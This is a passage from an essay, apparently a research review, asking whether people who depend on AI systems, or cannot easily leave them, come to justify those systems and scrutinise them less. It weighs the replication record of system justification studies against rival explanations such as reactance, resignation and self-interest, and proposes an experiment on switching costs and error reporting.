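Dissonance may not have caused even this smaller effect. Students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Those who wrote against their own opinion did feel more uncomfortable and conflicted than the rest. But among the students who had a choice, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to the policy. That is not what we would expect if people change their minds to relieve discomfort.

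This does not directly test the claim that people rationalize what they can't escape. If anything, that claim requires that people have no choice, whereas the classic dissonance effect requires that they have one. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues also stress in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that they did not set out to disprove dissonance theory and that other kinds of experiment may still support it.

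The comparison is useful mainly because the two bodies of research are similar. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier experiments of the same type, going back to 1967. Most had fewer than 25 people per condition, and none was preregistered. Many of the experiments on dependence and costly exit had groups of about that size. A long record of successes with samples this small is weaker evidence than it seems.

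### Do people with low status defend the system more?

Surveys can reach far more people than experiments, and most of the large ones have tested the status-legitimacy hypothesis, the idea that disadvantaged people sometimes see the system as more legitimate than advantaged people do. The reasoning is that a poor person who dislikes her society but still lives by its rules faces a conflict, which she can resolve by deciding that the society is fair.

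In 2013, Mark Brandt tested the hypothesis by checking whether people of lower status trusted the authorities more. He used many years of American surveys and data from countries around the world, and his measures of status included income, education, social class and gender. According to FORRT's entry on *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, the average effect was usually the opposite of the prediction or practically zero. Brandt concluded that the effect "is not a robust phenomenon".

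The larger follow-up, *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues, 2020), surveyed 12,788 people in 30 countries on how they saw their own status and how legitimate they found the social system. People who rated their own status higher also rated the system as more legitimate. The researchers included supporters and critics of system justification theory. One of them, Jojanneke van der Toorn, led the studies of dependence on authorities and supervisors.

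Brandt and colleagues also looked for conditions that might reverse the pattern. According to the theory, low-status people should be most likely to defend the system in countries with extensive civil liberties or a strong belief in merit, because they seem more responsible for their own position there. Brandt and colleagues tested these conditions along with inequality, the stability of the hierarchy, self-esteem, and how strongly people identified with their group. Some of these weakened the relation between status and legitimacy, but none reversed it.

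A few studies have supported the hypothesis, and Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that the record is mixed. In *Across borders and time*, Valdes (2025) compared China and the United States and found that people who felt higher in status justified the system more in both countries. In China, measures of objective status, such as income, gave the hypothesis weak and inconsistent support. His analysis of 42 countries also mostly favoured the simpler explanation that people approve of systems that serve them or their group.

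Valdes's study of New Zealand's 2023 election gave the theory more support. People's approval of the system generally followed their political interests. But some disadvantaged people who had backed the losing side continued to justify the system, and feeling that the system was under threat explained this better than hope for the future did. This suggests that threat may matter during a real political event even if reading a short article has no effect. However, Valdes only observed how threatened people felt, so other differences between people could explain the result.

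### Why status is a poor measure of dependence

The surveys on status are strong evidence against the idea that the worst-off generally defend the system most. They are much weaker evidence about dependence, because a person's status can differ from how much she depends on the system. By Emerson's definition, she depends on it if she needs something from it and can't easily get it elsewhere. A judge has high status, but her salary, pension and authority all come from the state. A farm labourer who works for cash and never sees a doctor may have low status and need little from the government.

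People with high status may depend on the system more than people with low status do, because they have more to lose if it collapses. Their greater approval could partly be an effect of that dependence. Low status also brings worse treatment, which gives people good reasons to disapprove of the system however much they depend on it. A survey that compares only rich and poor respondents can't separate the effects of dependence and treatment.

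Income could be an even worse measure of dependence on AI. A well-paid programmer may depend on AI far more than a warehouse worker does, so ranking people's dependence by their income could reverse the true order.

Murayama, Miura and Kitamura (2023), in *The COVID-19 pandemic and system justification*, came closer by measuring dependence itself. They found that Japanese people who depended more on the healthcare system during the pandemic also saw it as more legitimate. This fits the American findings on employees and their supervisors, and healthcare was something people needed at the time. But here too, the approval may have come before the dependence.

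In the same paper, Murayama and colleagues tested the effect of threat in two ways. People who felt the healthcare system was under threat did not justify it more, and neither did people who read a foreign journalist's criticism of how Japan's hospitals had coped. The Japanese evidence therefore supports a relation between dependence and approval, but not an effect of threat.

### How defenders of the theory can reply

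Jost first answers critics by saying that the motive varies in strength with the person and the situation. He also accepts that criticism can turn people against a system in the long run, even if they defend it at first. This is reasonable, and it means that one failed experiment can't refute the theory. But if researchers identify only afterwards the conditions under which the effect appears, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Brandt and colleagues' survey is valuable partly because it did specify conditions, and the predicted reversal still did not appear.

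A second reply is that the effect of dependence may vary by culture. Mazepus and van Leeuwen note that most of the evidence for it comes from North America, where people may be unusually individualistic and tolerant of unequal outcomes. Van der Toorn and colleagues found in 2010 that Hungarians justified their workplaces less than Americans did. So dependence might raise approval in Canada but not in Ukraine. However, the Japanese result on healthcare fits this explanation poorly, because Japan is not usually considered individualistic.

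Kakimoto and Kitamura suggest a different cultural explanation for the failures to find an effect of threat. After years of economic stagnation, and then the pandemic, people in Japan may already feel that their system is under threat, so reading one more gloomy article doesn't make them feel more threatened. They propose repeating the experiments in the present-day United States to help separate the effects of culture from those of time. They also note that effects tend to be smaller online than in face-to-face experiments.

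The articles may also have been too weak to make anybody feel threatened, even though Kakimoto and Kitamura's readers noticed the criticism of Japan. In their first experiment, readers of the critical article agreed with it more than readers of the favourable article agreed with theirs (4.40 against 3.53 on a seven-point scale). Those who read the criticism also justified the system slightly less afterwards, though the difference fell just short of significance. The article may have persuaded some of them. In the second experiment, agreement was higher for the favourable article, so it is hard to know what effect the articles had.

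Sleegers and colleagues faced similar objections to their dissonance study and urge caution about explanations that appear only after a replication fails. They ask whether anybody would have complained about the pandemic if the study had succeeded. They also cite evidence that results usually differ little between laboratories running the same replication, which makes it less likely that small differences in setting explain most failures.

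Still, the point about weak manipulations is plausible for dependence in particular. A paragraph of text can't reproduce the position of a diabetic who has relied on one clinic for ten years, and such long dependence might have a much larger effect than anything in a laboratory. But if a paragraph is too weak to change what people think of their system, the large effects that researchers found in the original experiments, with 28 or 48 people, are more likely to be exaggerated.

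### How strong are the first two links?

The first link, from dependence to approval, is plausible but not established. People who depend more on an institution tend to think better of it, a pattern researchers have found among American employees and Japanese patients, and in schools and courts. The evidence that dependence *causes* the approval is much weaker. It comes from fairly small experiments that nobody seems to have directly repeated, and the largest found a slight difference in the opposite direction. If there is a general effect, it is probably small, and it may disappear or reverse when the institution fails to provide what people need from it, as in the flood story. The evidence for the separate claim about inescapability comes from even fewer people.

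The second link, from approval to lower scrutiny, is a reasonable hypothesis, but it has had fewer tests and there is little evidence for it. Mazepus and van Leeuwen's data offer some support. In all five countries, students who considered the government more legitimate were less ready to protest against its decision. But a person may decline to protest because she has examined the decision carefully and thinks it is right. The main evidence for the stronger claim, that people avoid learning about the faults of what they trust, is still Shepherd and Kay's experiments, especially the one with 58 participants.

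## When does being stuck lead to protest or resignation instead?

People who cannot leave a system may come to approve of it, but they may also fight it, complain about it, or put up with it while still thinking it bad. When they do approve, the cause may be ordinary self-interest or group loyalty rather than a special motive to believe in the system.

### Certain and avoidable restrictions

Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to resist a restriction or win back a lost freedom. In a 1966 experiment, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning they could not choose it as a gift. Rationalization would have made the record seem less desirable.

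In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) tried to explain why people sometimes rationalize a restriction and sometimes resist it, which is called reactance. They noticed that in studies of rationalization, people usually faced something that had already happened or definitely would. In studies of reactance, people nearly always had a way around the restriction. For example, someone who can't have a record as a gift can still buy it in a shop. Laurin and colleagues therefore predicted that people would rationalize a restriction that was certain, but resist the same restriction if it might still fall through.

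In the first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that their government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which was likely. Students told the change was certain liked lower limits more than those who read nothing about a change (p = .04). Students told it was likely liked them less than those who read nothing about a change, though this difference was not quite significant (p = .06). Both effects came from students who drove often. Those who rarely drove had little freedom at stake, and their attitudes hardly differed between groups.

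Laurin and colleagues also tested whether the students had simply taken the government's certainty as a sign that the policy was good. They had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. If certainty alone made a ban seem sensible, the country should not have mattered. But people who read that an American ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them than did people who read the same about India. When the ban was only likely, those who read about America said it mattered more, even if there was just a small chance that officials would reject the ban.

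The p-values for this second experiment look too small, because the paper appears to treat comparisons of two groups as if they involved four. Recalculating from the published test statistics gives a p-value of about .06 when Americans who faced a certain ban are compared with those who read about no ban. For Americans who faced a very likely ban, the same comparison gives about .10. The differences between the American and Indian versions remain significant, so the main result still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper reports.

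If Laurin and colleagues are right, even a slim chance of avoiding a restriction can turn acceptance into resistance. They suggest this could help explain the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East, when people saw similar regimes fall and realized that their own might not be permanent. They also expect that people would hardly rationalize some restrictions, however certain, such as an announcement that the state would arrange all Americans' marriages from now on.

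Most people who choose to use an AI model can switch to another, and companies sometimes reverse unpopular decisions. These users may be more inclined to resist restrictions, as some did when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model. Someone whose government uses an AI system to decide on her benefits faces a restriction that is closer to certain, and she may be more likely to rationalize it.

She may also not think of it as a restriction. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found in *Response to restrictive policies* that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. A benefits claimant with three forms to fill in by Friday is unlikely to spend much time thinking about how the software limits her options.

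### When a change takes effect

Laurin later ran three field studies, one of them preregistered, on a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency (*Inaugurating Rationalization*, 2018). In each case, people rationalized the change more once it had taken effect. According to Jost, Americans rated Trump's election more favourably a week after his inauguration than a week before it, and this was true of Democrats as well as Republicans.

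Everybody knew in early January that Trump would become president, so the change in attitudes can't be due to his presidency becoming certain. Living under the new arrangement seems to matter as well. Other things also change in a week, and an inauguration brings a lot of flattering publicity, but a bottle ban brings very little, so publicity is unlikely to explain all three results. People may also have feared something worse and been relieved, which would be learning from experience.

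In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin concludes that polls about a planned policy will overestimate opposition to it once it begins. How much attitudes shift seems to depend on the issue. The association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, while attitudes shifted less after the Court legalised same-sex marriage.

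This matters for the timing of oversight. A city that plans to screen housing applications with AI will probably hear the most objections before the system starts. If the city waits a year to choose an inspector, it may face less pressure to appoint one, even if the system has the faults people feared.

Laurin and her co-authors ran all of these studies, and they ran the 2012 experiments before preregistration became common. These studies deserve the same caution as the experiments on dependence.

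### Complaining when you can't leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond when an organisation gets worse. People can leave (exit), or complain and try to change it (voice). Leaving is often less trouble, so people who can leave may not bother to complain. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most determined critics. Public money also protected it from the loss of revenue.

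People who can't leave can only push for change by complaining, so on this argument they should complain more. But Hirschman also thought that organisations take complaints more seriously from people who could leave. A hospital that can't replace its diagnostic AI system might complain to the provider every week and get nowhere, while a single complaint might be enough if it could switch next month. So being stuck could increase scrutiny and still weaken oversight, unless a regulator or a court can act on the complaints.

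The emigration experiments suggest the opposite, because women who read that Canada was hard to leave found less fault with it. But the women had no chance to complain to anyone who could change their pay, and the experiments lasted a single session. Hirschman expected that people who had given up a lot to join an organisation might at first deceive themselves about its decline, but would fight harder than other members to reverse it once they could no longer ignore it. If he was right, rationalization and protest can be two stages of the same process, and a short experiment will detect only the first.

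### Giving up without approving

People can also stop complaining without changing their minds. The communication scholar Joseph Turow describes resignation as believing that something unwanted is inevitable and feeling powerless to prevent it. Turow, Hennessy and Draper studied resignation in a 2015 survey about personal data, published as *The Tradeoff Fallacy*. More than half of Americans did not want to lose control over their information but believed they already had, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans resigned to giving up personal data, study finds*.

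Turow and his colleagues found that most people who hand over data for a discount do so because they expect companies to collect it anyway, not because they consider the exchange fair, as marketers tend to assume. Anyone who looked only at their behaviour would have mistaken resignation for approval. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. An office worker who uses the company's chatbot every day and never complains may like it, or may have concluded that nobody would listen to a complaint.

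Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that resignation is a rational response to surveillance and that companies encourage it through their routine practices. Unlike people who rationalize, resigned people still want something better, so they might well vote for stricter rules if somebody proposed them, but they are unlikely to start a campaign for those rules themselves.

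Research on gig workers raises a similar problem. *Dependence and precarity in the platform economy* (Schor, Attwood-Charles and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 112 people in the Boston area who earned money through seven platforms, including Uber, Airbnb and the odd-jobs service TaskRabbit. Some needed the money for basic expenses such as rent, while others used it to top up another income. Those who needed the money were less satisfied, the opposite of what we would expect if dependence generally raised approval.

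Workers who depended on the platform also had more to be dissatisfied about. Those with another income generally earned more per hour and had more freedom in how they worked, so the interviews can't separate the effect of needing a platform from the effect of being treated worse by it. Dissatisfied workers may also still see the platform as legitimate, since a driver can hate her pay and still think Uber has every right to set it. Even so, the result contrasts with van der Toorn and colleagues' survey, in which American employees who depended more on their jobs saw their supervisors as more legitimate. This may be partly because it is easier to have a decent relationship with a supervisor than with an app.

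Schor and colleagues argue that dependence helps platforms control workers who have no other income. A driver who needs the money for rent can't risk losing access to the app by ignoring its instructions, as someone driving for pocket money can. This kind of dependence could reduce scrutiny of operators without making people approve of them. A freelance translator who needs an agency's work might notice that its AI system makes serious errors but keep quiet for fear of losing the next job.

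### Does approval need a motive of its own?

In *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory* (2018), Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears questioned whether people have a separate motive to justify the system, and introduced the social identity model of system attitudes. They accept that disadvantaged people sometimes defend the system, but attribute this to group attachment.

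Rubin and colleagues base their fuller version of the model on two needs: to see social reality accurately and to belong to a group one can be proud of. The need for accuracy might lead a company's secretaries to acknowledge that the directors rank above them, without wanting to keep it that way. The need for pride can lead members of a low-ranking group to support the rules if they expect to rise under them. People can also support a system out of pride in a larger group, as when a poor American defends the American economy because she is proud of her country. Rubin and colleagues list eight such routes in all, including fear that the group will look bitter if it complains.

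The two theories disagree about who should defend the system. In one, the motive to justify the system competes with loyalty to a disadvantaged group, so the members who care least about the group should defend the system most. The social identity model mostly predicts the opposite, as long as people see the social order as stable and legitimate. Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification*, tested this by combining 84 papers covering 395,855 participants.

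Across all groups, people who identified more strongly with their group justified the system slightly more, with a correlation of 0.11. For low-status groups, the correlation was 0.01, which fits neither theory's main prediction. The correlation within low-status groups depended heavily on which group people identified with. It was about 0.30 for the nation, about −0.33 for political identities such as being a feminist, and close to zero for ordinary identities such as gender or ethnicity.

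Caricati and colleagues then divided these ordinary identities by whether the ranking of the groups had been changing, counting gender and ethnicity as changing and social class and university rank as unchanging. The correlation was 0.11 for the unchanging rankings and −0.03 for the changing ones. This agrees with the social identity model, but the analysis was exploratory, and four of the five authors had developed or defended that model. None of the studies they combined directly manipulated how strongly people identified with a group, so the correlations can't establish causation.

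Some experiments do support the model. Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues ran three with 1,100 women in total (*Why do women support socio‐economic systems that favour men more?*). Women who identified strongly with other women supported a system that had favoured men, but mainly when they were hopeful about future equality. A separate motive to justify the system would imply more support when group motives were in the background, but the experiments did not consistently find this. In two other experiments, Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2023) found that women justified the system more when their shared national identity was more prominent in their minds.

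Jost, Bertin and colleagues (2023) reply that most of the model's hypotheses assume that people already see the system as legitimate and stable, which is what needs explaining. They also object that people can recognise a difference in status without thinking it fair, and that the model can't explain why members of the same group differ in how much they justify the system. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), who defend the model, answer in *Social identity explanations of system justification* that both theories start from existing arrangements, including whatever legitimacy these already have. They add that people can defend these arrangements in a biased way to protect their group's image.

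Jost's first objection is good, since an account of why women accept unequal pay can't start by assuming that they think it's fair. But it doesn't show that a separate motive exists. The theory claims that justifying the system makes people feel better, and evidence of this would be one reason to believe in such a motive. Valdes looked for it in four waves of survey data. In a simpler analysis, people who justified the system more went on to report higher life satisfaction, which in turn predicted a higher sense of their own status. The effect disappeared when he used more robust methods.

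The social identity model also doesn't easily explain the experiments on costly exit. If group pride explained the results, reading that Canada was hard to leave should have made people identify more with Canada, but in Laurin's pilot tests it didn't. With AI, identity probably matters most where people see a system as belonging to their own side. A French official might defend a French model out of national pride, even if she never uses it and her office could easily replace it.

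### Interests, habits and good reasons

Self-interest may explain much of the approval that comes with dependence. An illustrator who earns her living with an image generator has an obvious reason to oppose a law banning it. In an interview with Volts, Jost accepts that self-interest and fear of reprisal matter, but says they can't fully explain why people participate in systems that harm them. The Canadian women are evidence for his view, because they gained no money or status by excusing a pay gap that disadvantaged them.

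Status quo bias is the tendency to stick with an existing option. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original 1988 tests in two preregistered experiments with 627 Americans. In one test, people chose between college jobs and were more likely to pick a job if the story said they already had it. The bias appeared in three of the four tests but not in a choice of car colour. This replication record is much better than that of the experiments on threat.

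People can have sensible reasons to stay with what they have, since switching takes effort and the alternative may be worse. They may also dislike losses more than they value equal gains, or assume without much thought that whatever exists is good. Xiao and colleagues describe a survey of about 1,500 American electricity customers in which about 60 per cent of households preferred their current service, however reliable it was. But a preference for the status quo can't explain the results of the emigration experiments, because Canada was the status quo for every participant and only the apparent difficulty of leaving varied.

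People who depend on a system may also approve of it because they have seen it work. In *Disentangling Reasons and Rationalizations*, Mitchell and Tetlock (2009) argue that political psychologists too quickly dismiss people's stated reasons for their views and look for hidden motives. They point out that people who seem to have different values may only disagree about the facts. A radiologist who has checked 5,000 scans against an AI system's readings knows more about its accuracy than a colleague who has read two articles about it, so her higher opinion of it may just be better informed.

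To separate facts from values, Mitchell and Tetlock had people judge invented societies. They specified all the facts, such as how many people were poor, and participants had nothing to gain from either answer. Researchers could do something similar for AI by showing radiologists the same record of errors, attributed either to the system they depend on or to an unnamed one. If the radiologists excused the errors only when told their own system had made them, their greater experience would be a less convincing explanation for their leniency.

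Suppose a law firm uses a single provider's model to review all its contracts, and switching becomes very expensive. System justification theory predicts that the lawyers will come to think better of the model because they are stuck with it. For each rival explanation, the table gives one observation that would support it instead.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over system justification |
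|---|---|
| Reactance | Lawyers who hear that the firm might still change its mind like the model less than lawyers who have heard nothing about being stuck with it. |
| Voice | Lawyers who can't switch report more of the model's errors than equally heavy users who can. |
| Resignation | Lawyers say in confidence that the model is bad, and abandon it as soon as the firm offers an easy alternative. |
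| Group identity | Approval rises with loyalty to the firm or the country that built the model, and not with how much a lawyer needs it. |
| Self-interest | Lawyers oppose rules that would cost them money but support rules that would protect them from the model's errors. |
| Status quo bias | Lawyers prefer the current model just as strongly when switching is cheap. |
| Good experience | Lawyers' opinions follow the model's error rate, and being stuck makes no difference once they have seen the same results. |

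Resignation is probably the hardest of these responses to tell from approval in existing data, because both lead to steady use and few complaints. Researchers can separate the two in a survey only if they ask what people would change about an AI system if they could, as well as how often people use it and how satisfied they are.

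## Is an AI system the kind of thing people justify?

Suppose a city council uses a language model to decide who gets a council flat, and turns down an applicant who has waited six years. She could blame, or come to defend, the model, the company that provides it, the council, or an economy in which offices can no longer work without AI. Most research on system justification concerns countries, governments and universities, so it isn't obvious which of these four counts as a "system" in the theory's sense.

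### Countries, cliques and families

Jost and Banaji had meant "system" to cover families too. Wakslak, Jost and Bauer (2011), in *Spreading Rationalization*, tested the theory on two such small systems. In their first experiment, 125 high school seniors on Long Island each read that American society was in decline, that teenage friendships were fragile and potentially harmful, or nothing. They then rated the United States and their school's popularity hierarchy on a nine-point scale. Wakslak and colleagues adapted the school questions from a standard questionnaire about countries, using statements such as "Every person has a fair shot at becoming popular".

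Pupils who read no passage gave the popularity hierarchy an average rating of 4.21. The average was 6.05 among those who read about fragile friendships and 5.63 among those who read about American decline. Ratings of the United States were also higher in both reading groups, averaging 6.19 after the passage about America and 5.77 after the one about friendships, compared with 4.71 among pupils who read neither. Wakslak and colleagues call this spreading rationalization, because criticism of one system made pupils defend another as well.

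The second experiment, with 60 students at New York University, replaced the popularity hierarchy with the family. Both passages raised students' ratings of their own families, but neither significantly raised their ratings of the United States, even though the theory had more evidence for countries than for any other kind of system. Wakslak and colleagues suggest that the link between the passage and the questions about the United States may have been too obvious.

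These results warrant the same caution as other work on threat. In the first experiment, pupils who read either passage scored about 1.2 standard deviations higher than the rest across both questionnaires, whereas the later Japanese experiments with critical articles found effects close to zero. The comparison groups read nothing, so a gloomy passage about something else might have had the same effect. Neither experiment varied participants' dependence.

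If the results hold, people can justify a system that is small and informal and has nobody in charge. But families and cliques are still arrangements between people, and they distribute things like status and attention. Wakslak and colleagues leave open whether criticism also makes people cling to familiar things unrelated to social systems, which might include a language model.

Adapting the questionnaire again is one rough way to sort the four candidates. A person can say whether a language model "operates as it should", but she could say the same of a washing machine. Asking whether something is set up so that people get what they deserve makes sense for an economy, or for a council that allocates flats with AI, but makes little sense for a model that drafts emails. A good opinion of a model may therefore be closer to liking a product than to thinking a social arrangement fair.

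### The model and its provider

A particular model is the weakest candidate. Few people depend on one model, except those who have built their work or habits around how it behaves, such as a programmer whose tuned instructions fail on any other. Most users can switch to a comparable model in minutes. Providers also replace their models often, and people seem to defend a system more when it is old. Jost cites experiments by Blanchar and Eidelman in which people supported capitalism, or India's caste system, more when they thought of it as long-standing.

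People may see a model as an expert authority. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) is about people who rely on language models for personal questions that have no checkable answer, though it is unclear whether this makes them feel less ownership of their decisions. But the authorities in van der Toorn's research, such as the police, had power over people, which a chatbot by itself rarely has. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) argues that people relate to AI partly as they do to other people and partly as they do to social systems. Loyalty is enough to explain why someone would defend a chatbot as she would defend a friend.

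A provider fits the theory better, since it sets rules for its customers and can close their accounts. Some customers can leave more easily than others. A student can cancel one subscription and start another the same evening, while a company that has built 200 internal tools on one provider's models might need a year to move.

Changing provider can also be easy for someone who can't give up AI. A translator might move between three providers as their prices change, yet be unable to meet a single deadline without at least one of them. The theory predicts that she will defend AI translation, because she is stuck with it. She might support a fine for any of the three companies and still oppose limits on machine translation. If a regulator made switching easier, she would depend less on each company but just as much on AI.

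### An institution that decides by AI

A public institution that uses AI to make decisions best meets the theory's conditions. A benefits claimant needs the money, can't take her claim to a rival office, and faces an authority with legal power over her. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) argue in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that a machine's outputs can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules, even if the machine doesn't understand its role as a human would. For example, an AI score of 34 matters to the claimant because the office has decided that anybody below 40 gets nothing.

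Distrust of an AI system can likewise be distrust of whoever uses it. Paaßen and colleagues describe a system that estimates a person's risk of illness. Even if independent agencies had certified it, a customer could reasonably distrust it when a health insurer uses it, because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate risks.

The best evidence on this kind of institution goes against the prediction. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*) asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to decide welfare claims. The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people. On a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program), claimants scored about 6 points lower than non-claimants in both countries. In Britain,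 telling people they could appeal made no significant difference.

Unlike the students in Kay and colleagues' experiments, welfare claimants were no more supportive than other people of a policy from the institution they depended on. They had good reason to object, since a wrongful rejection would hurt them and not the others. They may even have been defending the status quo, in which human officials still decided claims. So we can't infer from this result how claimants would see an AI program that had already been deciding their claims for five years.

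People seem to judge the program and the government together. In the British study, the less willing people were to let a program decide, the more they expected to lose trust in the government that used it (a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants). Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be to accept AI, even when they could earn money by guessing correctly. A council that consulted only the general public could therefore miss the objections of claimants, who depend on it most.

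### An economy organised around AI

Nearly everybody depends on the economy, including people who never open a chatbot, and leaving it is close to impossible. Psychologists measure economic system justification with a separate questionnaire. But Jost (2021) points out in *Précis for A Theory of System Justification* that the same person may defend capitalism and not the federal government. Someone could similarly defend the economy and still object to AI's role in it.

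She is especially likely to do so if she doesn't yet see AI as part of the status quo. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that conservatives were more averse to AI in uses such as driverless cars and medical diagnosis. Jost reports that conservatives justify the social system more in every country studied except France. Together, these findings suggest that people inclined to defend existing arrangements saw AI as something new, although two correlations can't establish a third. Wider use may not have changed this, since Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years.

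A threat from AI does not seem to make people defend the political system either. Researchers from LMU Munich and the University of Vienna found that the more people saw AI as replacing human labour, the less satisfied they were with democracy and the less they took part in political debates about future technology. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) describes the link as causal, though according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the researchers did not examine the psychological mechanism. People who withdraw from debate scrutinise AI less, but here their withdrawal did not come with greater approval of the political system.

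### Research on AI so far

Few researchers have applied system justification theory to AI. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that makes people feel dependent on AI, or stuck with it, and then measures whether they find it more legitimate. Some have suggested system justification as a possible explanation for results they already had, such as greater tolerance of unexplained automated decisions in less democratic countries.

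Writers also argue about whether the spread of AI is inevitable. A commentary published by Transforming Society, for example, denies that AI must spread unchecked. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether people judge AI more kindly after reading that it is bound to spread. The emigration experiments would be easy to adapt to test this.

Two qualitative studies describe something closer to compensatory control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports the case of Angela, who was juggling several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She asked a chatbot about grief, diet and problems at work, and felt a strong increase in agency. People in more stable circumstances used chatbots for fewer things and noticed smaller gains. In the online posts analysed in *Emotional Support with Conversational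 AI* (2026), users also said AI helped them regain a sense of control.

This looks like compensatory control, because people with unstable lives seem to get more from AI. But the experiments on God and government concerned belief in a powerful outside agent, whereas Angela felt more able to act for herself. Someone who feels more capable may have less need to believe that a provider, or anyone else, is keeping order for her.

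People also seem to like AI better when they keep some control over it. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* cites an experiment in which people became less averse to an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its results even slightly. We might expect the opposite from someone who wants a powerful agent to take charge. However, the experiment didn't first lower participants' sense of control over their own lives, so it doesn't test the theory directly.

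Approval of AI may also have little to do with dependence. *Conditional Values* (2026) finds that, across 24 countries, general optimism about science and technology is the strongest predictor of whether people think AI is good for humanity. Optimists probably also start using AI earlier, so they could be both more dependent on it and more approving of it without either causing the other.

### Predictions that could fail

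To rule out optimism and experience as explanations, researchers would have to compare people who use AI equally often and have seen it work equally well, but differ in how easily they could give it up. Institutions have no discomfort to relieve, so the prediction about them applies to the managers and officials who make their decisions.

| Group | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
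|---|---|---|
| Public | People who would find AI hard to give up think it fairer and want fewer restrictions on it. | They think it no fairer, or they think it fairer but want just as many restrictions. |
| Operators | Staff who would struggle without an AI tool report fewer of the errors they notice. | They report the errors they notice as often as other staff do, even if they notice fewer. |
| Institutions | As an AI system becomes costlier to replace, officials rate its faults as less serious and ask for fewer audits. | They ask for as many audits or more, or they cut audits only because they lack money or the contract forbids them. |

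### An experiment on the cost of leaving

A researcher could test the claim by hiring 1,200 people to summarise insurance complaints for four weeks, all with the same AI tool and the same number of tasks. A third could switch at any time to another tool of similar quality and keep their settings and saved work. Another third could also switch, but would have to spend two unpaid days setting everything up again. The rest could switch freely, but would read that a tool they don't use is hard to leave. This last group copies Laurin's comparison with Germany, and would show whether people simply assume that tools which are hard to leave must be good.

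Groups of 400 should be large enough to detect even a small effect. The experiment would test dependence on one tool. To test dependence on AI in general, the alternative would have to be working without AI.

Researchers have already randomised access to an AI tool and then taken it away. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three trials in which Liu and colleagues withdrew an AI assistant without warning. People who had lost the assistant solved 57 per cent of fraction problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had one. So even brief use can leave people performing worse without the tool than if they had never used it.

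In the proposed experiment, the tool's summaries would contain 20 deliberate errors, and participants could press a button to report any they found. After some tasks, the researchers would ask them privately whether the summary was correct. Someone who admits noticing an error but didn't report it may be excusing the tool, while someone who never noticed it may just be paying too little attention.

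Participants would then choose three articles to read from a list of nine, some about faults in their own tool and some about faults in another. If the people who would lose two days' pay avoided only the articles about their own tool, they would probably be protecting it. Shepherd and Kay's participants only rated titles, so having participants spend time reading the articles they choose would be a stronger measure.

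The researchers would measure support for restrictions by asking participants for their opinions on several proposed rules and offering them a real petition to sign. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. Because information alone can change these answers, all participants would have to read the same description of the tool.

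Self-interest could also change participants' views on AI rules. Heinrich and Witko argue in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* that both self-interest and concern for society are likely to shape people's views on such rules. The list of rules should therefore include one that would inconvenience participants, such as a daily limit on use, and one that would protect them, such as compulsory disclosure of known errors. Self-interest would give participants a reason to oppose the limit but not the disclosure.

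People may also be influenced by what others do. In *Would I regret being different*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people to imagine that they had written a report that disappointed a client. Participants felt more regret when they imagined having consulted an AI tool than when they imagined having asked a senior analyst, but the gap was smaller when AI was the norm at the firm. A study of whether people justify AI systems should therefore give all participants the same figure for how many people change tools, to keep such norms constant.

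If the theory is right, people who would lose two days' pay by switching tools will report fewer of the errors they notice, avoid criticising their own tool and support fewer restrictions, including those that protect them. If they think better of the tool but still report its errors, dependence raises approval without reducing this kind of scrutiny. If they report more errors than everyone else, that would support Hirschman's view that people who can't leave complain more. On the last day, the researchers could offer everyone a free switch to the other tool for another month of work. Participants who had only resigned themselves to their tool should accept, while those who had come to believe in it should stay.

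## Do people who use AI more want less oversight of it?

Most Americans, including most heavy users, want more regulation of AI. Heavy users are somewhat more content with the current rules, but the difference is small and could have several causes other than dependence.

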